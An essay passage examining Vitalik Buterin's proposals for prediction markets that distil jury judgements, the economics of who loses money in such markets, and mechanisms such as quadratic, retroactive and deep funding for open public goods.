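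Much of the Community Writer consists of models that predict what human raters would decide, although X still asks the raters. Buterin wants to go further with what he calls distilled human judgement, an idea he takes from Robin Hanson. It starts with a process that a community trusts but finds too slow and expensive for everyday use, such as a careful jury. For each decision, a sponsor opens a small subsidized market on what the jury would say. People act on the market price in all but 0.01% of cases, when the jury meets and its verdict determines which traders get paid. Traders don't know in advance which cases the jury will hear, so they have reason to try to predict its verdict every time.

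In the info finance essay, Buterin sketches a version of the idea for Community Notes, and he has since applied it in deep funding, which divides money among projects. The program entry for *Prediction markets for distilled human judgement*, a 2025 talk at the Ethereum conference EthCC, presents the idea more ambitiously, as a way to combine AI agents and keep them aligned with humanity.

Reviewing only a small sample of decisions could save a lot of money. If a million decisions each need a $500 review, reviewing them all costs $500 million. Reviewing 0.01% of them, or 100 decisions, costs $50,000. The sponsor also has to subsidize the markets. In the earlier example of an AI trader that needs 10 cents for research, the sponsor expects to lose 10 cents per market, or $100,000 across a million markets. The total is about $150,000, or 0.03% of the cost of full review, and most of it pays for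 predictions.

This calculation assumes that every market rewards good research, but only 100 of them have a verdict. Buterin mentions three ways to settle the others: reverse the trades and refund everyone, pay everyone zero, or treat the answer favored by the average price as correct. He doesn't choose between them, and they give traders very different incentives.

### Settling the cases that nobody reviews

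If the sponsor reverses the trades, a trader earns money only in the one market in 10,000 that goes to the jury. The expected profit of 10 cents shrinks to a thousandth of a cent, which will not pay for any research.

The sponsor can restore the incentive by making every stake 10,000 times as large. The expected subsidy is still $100,000, because the sponsor would lose about $1,000 in each of the 100 reviewed markets. But a trader who previously risked 62 cents in a market must now deposit about $6,200, which will almost always earn nothing. At an interest rate of 5% a year, tying up that sum for a day costs 85 cents, more than eight times the expected profit. Traders could use one deposit to cover many markets, because few will go to review at the same time. But if an unlucky trader owed more than the deposit, somebody else would have to bear the loss.

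Paying everyone zero avoids most of this problem, though it sounds harsher. Each contract becomes a lottery ticket that pays, say, $10,000 if the jury reviews the case and says yes. If traders think a yes is 70% likely, the ticket is worth 70 cents and the ticket for no is worth 30 cents, so the two prices together give the forecast. Traders need little capital, and the sponsor uses the money from losing tickets to help pay the rare winners.

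Either way, payment is extremely irregular. An AI that trades in all million markets can expect about 100 reviews, enough for skill to outweigh luck. For a person who knows something about one case, the chance that it will be reviewed is 0.01%. The scheme therefore favors large automated traders over people with local knowledge, although attracting those people is one of the main reasons to use a market instead of buying a forecast from an AI.

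Settling on the market's own price keeps payments regular, but it changes what traders are predicting. Suppose yes trades at 80 cents and a trader is certain that the jury would say no. A contract for no costs 20 cents and, if the trader expects the price to stay where it is, can be expected to pay only if there is a review. With reviews in 0.01% of cases, the trader should expect to lose almost all of the 20 cents. Buying yes would earn nearly 20 cents on average, even though the jury would disagree. For buying no to break even, the jury would have to review 20% of cases, or 200,000 out of a million, at a cost of $100 million.

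Traders might still converge on the jury's answer if they all expect each other to, especially when that answer is obvious. In a close case, however, anyone who pushes the average price past 50% decides which side wins. Under ordinary settlement, a manipulator loses money to better-informed traders. But here a successful manipulator makes money, so this option is the weakest of the three.

Whichever rule the sponsor uses, it also matters which cases the jury reviews. Buterin suggests picking them at random, picking the most heavily traded, or combining the two. Reviewing the most heavily traded cases lets traders draw the jury's attention to a disputed price, but a scammer could escape review by keeping trading quiet. Random selection prevents this, but 100 reviews are a small sample. If a type of case makes up 1% of the decisions, or 10,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that the jury never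 reviews one. Traders could then misjudge all 10,000 without anyone finding out, so a sponsor should probably set aside some reviews for rare but important types.

### When the jury is wrong

Traders earn money by predicting the jury's decisions, including its mistakes. If jurors tend to believe famous people, a trader who knows a celebrity is lying should still bet that the jury will side with the celebrity. The market then repeats the jury's bias in a million decisions. More accurate trading makes this worse, because it removes random errors that might occasionally have produced the right answer.

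A captured jury is more dangerous still, because someone who controls 100 verdicts can shift what traders expect in all the other cases without paying for any trades. If the raters of Community Notes served as the jury, the Telegram channel's followers would have this power. Traders would learn which notes attract organized opposition and mark them down before the opposition formed.

The low number of reviews also makes the jury easier to protect. A sponsor could spend $5,000 on each case instead of $500, which would pay for larger panels, randomly chosen jurors and time to hear both sides. The 100 reviews would still cost $500,000 in total. Jurors should not see the market price before they decide, because if they defer to it, traders are again predicting each other.

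Some questions can be checked more objectively than by a jury. Buterin discusses markets that predict the results of repeating published experiments. The expensive process in these markets is the new experiment, and he says that trials have gone well so far. A repeated experiment can go wrong too, but its outcome depends much less on anyone's opinions.

For Community Notes, predictions are not yet good enough to replace most human rating. Even with its filters, the Community Writer had notes approved on only about 8 to 11% of the posts from the main feeds for which it submitted one. This rate understates how well its models predict, because many notes fail for lack of ratings, and its developers set the filters to produce many approved notes without exceeding X's limits. Still, a rate this low gives X little reason to leave 99.99% of decisions to a prediction.

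### The engine and the steering wheel

DailyCoin's *Vitalik Buterin Challenges Prediction Markets to Join "Info Finance"* quotes Buterin comparing the market to an "engine" and the trusted process outside finance to a "steering wheel". Traders put in the effort because they can profit from finding information first, and the human process determines what they are trying to predict.

The image implies that a market can make a trusted judgement faster and cheaper, but cannot replace an institution that nobody trusts. A community can use a price to estimate what its jury would probably decide, but not to work out whether the jury deserves its trust. People must already accept the jury for other reasons, such as fair selection or a good record.

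Buterin's other main example is the DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, whose members govern shared funds or software by voting on a blockchain. Members face more votes than they have time for, so they don't vote or they hand their votes to delegates, who may end up with most of the power. Buterin suggests that people and AIs could bet on how members would vote, while members actually vote on only a few proposals, which they would have time to study. But in many DAOs votes are proportional to the tokens a member owns, and if one owner has enough tokens to win the real votes, traders will predict that owner's wishes on all the other proposals.

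## Who pays for information and for the open tools that produce it

Informed traders can profit only if somebody else loses, whether a market predicts an election or a jury's verdict. In mid-February 2026 Buterin published a post on X about who loses and why they would keep trading. According to HODL FM's *Vitalik Buterin warns prediction markets risk*, he named three kinds of participant: naive traders, who are mistaken; info buyers, who lose money on purpose to learn something; and hedgers, who accept a small average loss in return for protection against a risk.

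### Naive traders and the drift toward gambling

Naive traders supply most of the money today. Buterin sees nothing immoral in taking it but calls it "cursed" to rely on it too much. Gizmodo's *Ethereum Creator Starting to Think This Whole Prediction Market Thing Might be Gambling* quotes him as arguing that this reliance "gives the platform the incentive to seek out traders with dumb opinions" and to build a community that attracts more of them. He calls the result "corposlop", meaning products from respectable-looking companies that do whatever brings in the most profit. He has also profited from other people's mistakes himself. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Profits $70,000 on Polymarket*, he made $70,000 from $440,000 by betting against events whose odds he thought the crowd had inflated.

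Whitaker and Mazlish had described the shortage of losing traders before Buterin's info finance essay. *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money"* (2024) quotes their argument that prediction markets attract few savers, because bets do not build wealth, and few gamblers, because the questions are slow and obscure. Platforms have since grown by offering questions that gamblers like. *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* puts sports at about 65% of a year's trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, and science and technology at 1.2%. The sports share is higher on American platforms. DL News' *Prediction markets no riskier than stock markets* put it above 90% on Kalshi in December 2025, and Santa Clara University's *Sports betting and prediction markets will produce a lot of losers* gives 85 to 90% for US prediction markets as a whole. In early 2026 Polymarket added bets on cryptocurrency prices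 over five minutes. Few people need forecasts like these unless they have bet on the question, so rising volume is poor evidence that the public is learning more.

*Vitalik Calls Out Prediction Markets* (Capozzalo and Omelchenko, 2026) cites a study in which roughly 70% of Polymarket traders lost money. By May 2026 the top 1% of accounts had taken about three-quarters of the gains, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Polymarkets losers discovering age old truth* (2026), which describes such figures as normal for betting. Polymarket's users lost at about the same rate as British online sports bettors, and in 2015, 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits. The comparison suggests that Polymarket is no more unfair than other betting sites, but it also supports Buterin's complaint that the business has come to resemble them.

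Some winners know the answer in advance. According to *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets*, a US special forces soldier bet $30,000 on the capture of Venezuela's President Maduro and collected more than $400,000. The Justice Department indicted him in April 2026. *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, July 2026) discusses a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on words he was about to scroll onto the president's screen.

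These cases are awkward for info finance, which exists to pay people for what they know. An insider's bet makes the price more accurate, but as Platypus Economics argues, people who suspect they are trading against an insider may stop trading, which leaves nobody to pay for the information. A more accurate price can also harm people who never traded. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes how insiders' bets reveal what armed forces are planning.

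### Buterin's defense in December 2025

Two months before his critical post, Buterin was still defending the industry. He responded to the charge that bets reward people for causing harm by arguing that an official who could cause a disaster could already profit by short-selling shares, which means betting that their prices will fall. This answer is fair for large disasters but weaker for small events that one person controls. Hardly any share price depends on whether a president says a particular word, so a market on that word creates a reward that did not exist before. DL News reports that a National Football League executive raised a similar objection to bets on whether broadcasters would say phrases such as "late hit".

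More broadly, Buterin defended prediction markets by comparing them with social media. Someone who announces on social media that a war is certain gains attention at once and faces no penalty for being wrong. As Benzinga (2025) quotes him, "there's no real accountability". If the same person bet on that claim in a market and was wrong, they would lose money. He recalled reading frightening headlines, checking Polymarket and feeling calmer because traders put the chance of anything unusual at only 4%. He also cited Elon Musk's 2024 statement that civil war in Britain was inevitable, made when Polymarket's price implied a 3% chance.

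That comparison supports the view that prices are useful to readers, though a few remembered cases cannot show how accurate the prices are. That usefulness does not help the traders who lose money. The two kinds of platform also overlap. Gizmodo notes that Polymarket and Kalshi have let social media accounts that pose as insiders and spread misinformation use their badges.

### Info buyers and the free-rider problem

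When an info buyer subsidizes a market, everyone else can read the price for free. Suppose 200 hospitals would each save $100 if they knew how severe the next flu season would be, and a good forecast needs a $3,000 subsidy. The forecast is worth $20,000 to the hospitals together, but no single hospital will buy it.

Cheap AI traders reduce the free-rider problem. If they cut the subsidy to $50, any one of the hospitals would gain by paying it alone, even though the other 199 would benefit too. For small questions, then, the AI traders Buterin hoped for in 2024 would partly solve the problem he worried about in 2026. Free riding remains a problem when the research is expensive, nobody gains much individually, or the market needs a large subsidy to resist manipulation.

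A buyer could also keep the price secret, but then the public would learn nothing. Companies including Google and Hewlett-Packard have run internal markets, and Hewlett-Packard's beat its official sales forecasts by 40%. Almost none of these markets lasted. The employees who championed them moved on, and managers preferred forecasts they could control. AI traders would remove the need to recruit hundreds of employees, but managers could still ignore forecasts they dislike. A commenter on *Forecasting newsletter looking back at 2021* recalls that Robin Hanson has often said that the hardest part of the enterprise is finding a customer willing to pay for information.

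### Hedgers and the biotech investor

Buterin puts his hopes in hedgers because they can lose money on average and still be satisfied with what they bought. His example, reported in MyToken's *Ethereum Co-Founder Warns Prediction Markets Are Sliding into "Corposlop"*, is an investor who owns biotech shares that will lose value if a certain party wins an election. The investor bets on that party, so if it wins, the payout offsets the loss on the shares.

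Suppose the shares will be worth $90,000 if the hostile party wins and $110,000 if it loses, and each result has a 50% chance. A contract that pays $1 if the hostile party wins costs 52 cents, and the investor buys 20,000 of them.

| | Hostile party wins | Hostile party loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Cost of contracts | −$10,400 | −$10,400 |
| Payout | $20,000 | $0 |
| Total | $99,600 | $99,600 |

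Without the contracts, the investor would have $100,000 on average. The hedge therefore costs $400, which goes to the traders who took the other side, and removes all of the political risk.

Forgone interest can make this trade a bad deal for both sides. According to CryptoSlate's *Buterin flags yield gap in prediction markets*, Buterin pointed out in August 2025 that money in most prediction markets earned nothing, while dollars elsewhere earned about 4% a year. If the election is a year away, the investor gives up $416 of interest, which more than doubles the cost of the hedge. The traders on the other side tie up $9,600 and give up $384, almost all of their expected profit. Buterin therefore wants contracts denominated in interest-bearing dollars, shares or ETH, Ethereum's currency. A payout in shares or ETH, however, could lose value just when the investor needs it.

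His larger proposal applies the same logic to household budgets. It would create a price index for each major category of goods and services in each region, with a prediction market on each index. An AI model on the user's own device would analyze their spending and assemble a basket of contracts to cover a chosen number of days of future expenses. If the user expects to spend $750 on rent next month and rents rise by 10%, the rent contracts should pay about $75 more. People could keep their savings in shares or ETH and hold these baskets for stability, and Buterin argues that they would no longer need currencies such as the dollar. Somebody would still have to collect thousands of local prices honestly. The resulting indexes would also be public goods, so part of the funding problem would shift to price collection.

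### How far hedgers can pay for public knowledge

Hedgers pay for forecasts of events that could cost them money. Agustin Lebron, a former quantitative trader, criticized prediction markets for lacking hedgers. A trader with a financial interest in the sector replied that an airline may pay for markets on hurricanes and a utility for markets on temperature. Hardly anyone has a comparable financial stake in the kinds of questions that first made info finance attractive, such as whether other laboratories can repeat a psychology experiment or whether a viral post is misleading.

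Even people with a real risk may prefer another product. *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* points out that they usually want to hedge the consequences of an event. The biotech investor cares about the share price, which could fall for reasons unrelated to the election, and an ordinary stock option would cover those too. Kalshi's popular contracts on US interest rates likewise compete with existing futures. Low liquidity is another obstacle. Van Haaster notes in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Prediction Markets' Focus on Sports and Crypto Comes at a Cost* that institutions will not hedge in a market without heavy trading and reliable settlement, but the market needs those institutions to generate heavy trading. Separate markets for every region and type of expense would spread the available money even more thinly.

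Hedging also affects what a price means. In the biotech example, the true probability is 50% but the contract costs 52 cents. Two cents hardly matter, but the gap grows when many people fear the same event and few can afford to insure them. If people value a dollar during a pandemic one and a half times as much as a dollar in normal times, a pandemic with a true probability of 10% will trade at about 14 cents:

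(0.10 × 1.5) / (0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.14.

Informed traders would profit from correcting a naive trader's mistake, but they have no reason to close this gap, because it pays them for bearing the risk. Readers could adjust a price for hedging if they knew the premium, but it changes with people's fears and is hard to measure. Hedgers would be most willing to fund markets on catastrophes, so the prices in those markets need the most careful reading.

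### What changed after November 2024

In November 2024, Buterin was content for Polymarket to be both a betting site and a news site. He thought the problem was that many other questions attract too few naive traders. By February 2026, he also worried that when naive traders are plentiful, platforms choose questions to please them. Chepkova (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Changes Stance on Prediction Markets*, contrasts this worry with his remark in December that prediction markets were "healthier" than traditional ones.

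Buterin gave up the assumption that a commercially successful platform would also be socially useful. His view of what markets can find out changed much less. In the February post, he still describes prediction markets as a useful complement to the news, and AI still has a large part in his plans, now as a personal adviser to hedgers as well as a trader.

Buterin has not given up on new platforms. In September 2026 the prediction market Trueo announced that it would move its main operations to Ethereum and build a more impartial way of settling bets. Park (2026), in *Onchain prediction market Trueo migrates to Ethereum*, quotes Buterin welcoming a contender dedicated to "being ethical and not corposlop". Fair settlement would matter a great deal to hedgers, who need their insurance to pay out. But we cannot tell from Trueo's good intentions who will lose money on its markets. Whale Alert's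 *Trueo says Ethereum mainnet will become its primary deployment* (2026) reports that Trueo's own token rose 900% within 24 hours. The announcement and Buterin's praise came too close together to separate their effects, but the immediate response was a burst of the short-term speculation he had criticized in February.

### Open tools that cannot charge their users

A market can collect fees from its traders, but many of the tools Buterin wants under d/acc have no such income. A company usually earns money from a technology by controlling it, through a patent, secret code or a database that only it can open. d/acc aims to minimize such points of control. If anyone may copy, run and change a tool, the developer has little left to sell. Buterin concludes in his January 2025 essay that d/acc needs strong public-goods funding.

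Buterin sees exceptions to this. Several grantees of Balvi, the fund he created to support research on Covid and other pandemic threats, are building successful businesses on open-source work. Community Notes is another partial exception, since a company pays for it. But he says the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, are proprietary. He thinks this damages public trust and encourages teams to compete for control of an industry instead of getting protective technology to everyone in time.

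Buterin accepts two criticisms of public-goods funding. Governments have used the idea to justify heavy-handed central planning, which gives power to elites who may abuse it. Funders also tend to reward whatever sounds good, and insiders who are socially skilled. To avoid central planning, he would distribute money by neutral rules and let many people take part. He finds it harder to keep funding from becoming a popularity contest, and each mechanism he has worked on addresses only part of that problem.

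### Quadratic and retroactive funding

Quadratic funding lets small donors direct a larger fund. Organizers add up the square roots of all the donations to a project, then square the total to get the amount the project should receive. The fund pays the difference between that amount and the donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project should receive 100² = $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project should receive $100 and the fund adds nothing. Organizers scale the payments down when the fund is too small.

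The formula rewards broad support but also cheating, since one person with 100 fake accounts can turn $100 into $10,000. Organizers therefore check identities and limit the matching for groups of donors who seem to act together. Buterin concedes that even without cheating, rounds quickly become popularity contests, in which projects must spend their time campaigning and software that ordinary users never see gets nothing.

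Retroactive funding pays for work after people have seen its results. It is based on the idea that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, lets a small group of badge holders decide what to fund, which reduces the need to campaign but makes personal ties to the badge holders more valuable.

dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, in *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, review six years of such experiments, which have distributed more than $150 million. Gitcoin, the best-known user of quadratic funding, grew from $38,000 in its first round in 2019 to $4.4 million in its fifteenth. Optimism's 24 badge holders could not tell large contributions from moderate ones in the first retroactive round, and by the third they had too much to read. The fourth round relied on numerical measures, which eased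 the work but favored projects that such measures capture well. Taking the median of the votes protected the results from self-interested voters, but it also flattened them, so that the top 1% of projects received only six times as much as the median project.

### Deep funding step by step

Buterin designed deep funding to reach the useful but obscure projects that popularity contests miss. It starts with an outcome that donors care about and maps the projects that contributed to that outcome. The map then traces what contributed to each project, such as the software libraries it uses, and continues back through several layers.

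Jurors then compare projects in pairs, deciding whether project A or project B contributed more to the outcome, and by how much. Buterin prefers these local questions because people answer global ones badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

Suppose donors give $1 million, and the jury decides that A contributed one and a half times as much as B. A's share is $600,000 and B's is $400,000. Library D deserves 20% of the credit for A and 10% of the credit for B, and library E deserves 10% of the credit for A. A then keeps $420,000, B keeps $360,000, E receives $60,000, and D receives $120,000 + $40,000 = $160,000 without its developers having to campaign for it.

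A real map has far too many links for a jury to assess. Anyone may submit an AI model that estimates all of them, while jurors examine a small random sample with plenty of time for each question. The mechanism combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers. If the jury says that D contributed twice as much to A as E did, while one model estimates four times as much and another estimates an equal amount, an equal mix of the two models on a logarithmic scale gives the jury's answer. The combined model then sets the payments for the whole map. This applies distilled human judgement to grants, using a contest between models instead of a market.

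As with other distilled judgements, the models will reproduce the jury's biases, for example if jurors undervalue documentation or security testing. Developers may also try to get popular projects to adopt their libraries just to collect the payments. Donors still choose the outcome, and that choice may matter more than any comparison further down the map.

Testing deep funding takes two measurements. Organizers can fairly easily hold back some of the jurors' answers and check whether the models predict them. They must also find out whether the money led to better or longer-lasting tools than another method would have, a problem that dwddao and colleagues consider unsolved for the whole field. One reader of their post asked what outcomes the $150 million had been meant to produce.

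### Nielsen's criticism and the size of the fund

The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen criticized Buterin's 2023 essay for not specifying how markets would have to change to produce the technologies it called for. Buterin's later texts answer much of this criticism. Liability would make companies pay for weak security, and he mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a way to encourage info defense. Sponsors could buy answers to small questions, people who want to hedge their own risks could pay for markets on them, and deep funding could divide grants among open projects.

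The answer is much weaker on how large the funds should be and who should pay into them. Quadratic, retroactive and deep funding all divide money that somebody has already decided to give. Kalshi and Polymarket handled more than $44 billion of trading in 2025, according to The Block, so a levy of about 0.34% on that year's volume would have raised as much as the $150 million that the Ethereum experiments distributed in six years. But a levy needs an authority that can collect it, and proponents of d/acc are wary of such authorities. Without a levy, open tools depend on voluntary donors, including Buterin. He has supported open research with grants through Balvi, but he put money into Polymarket as an investment.
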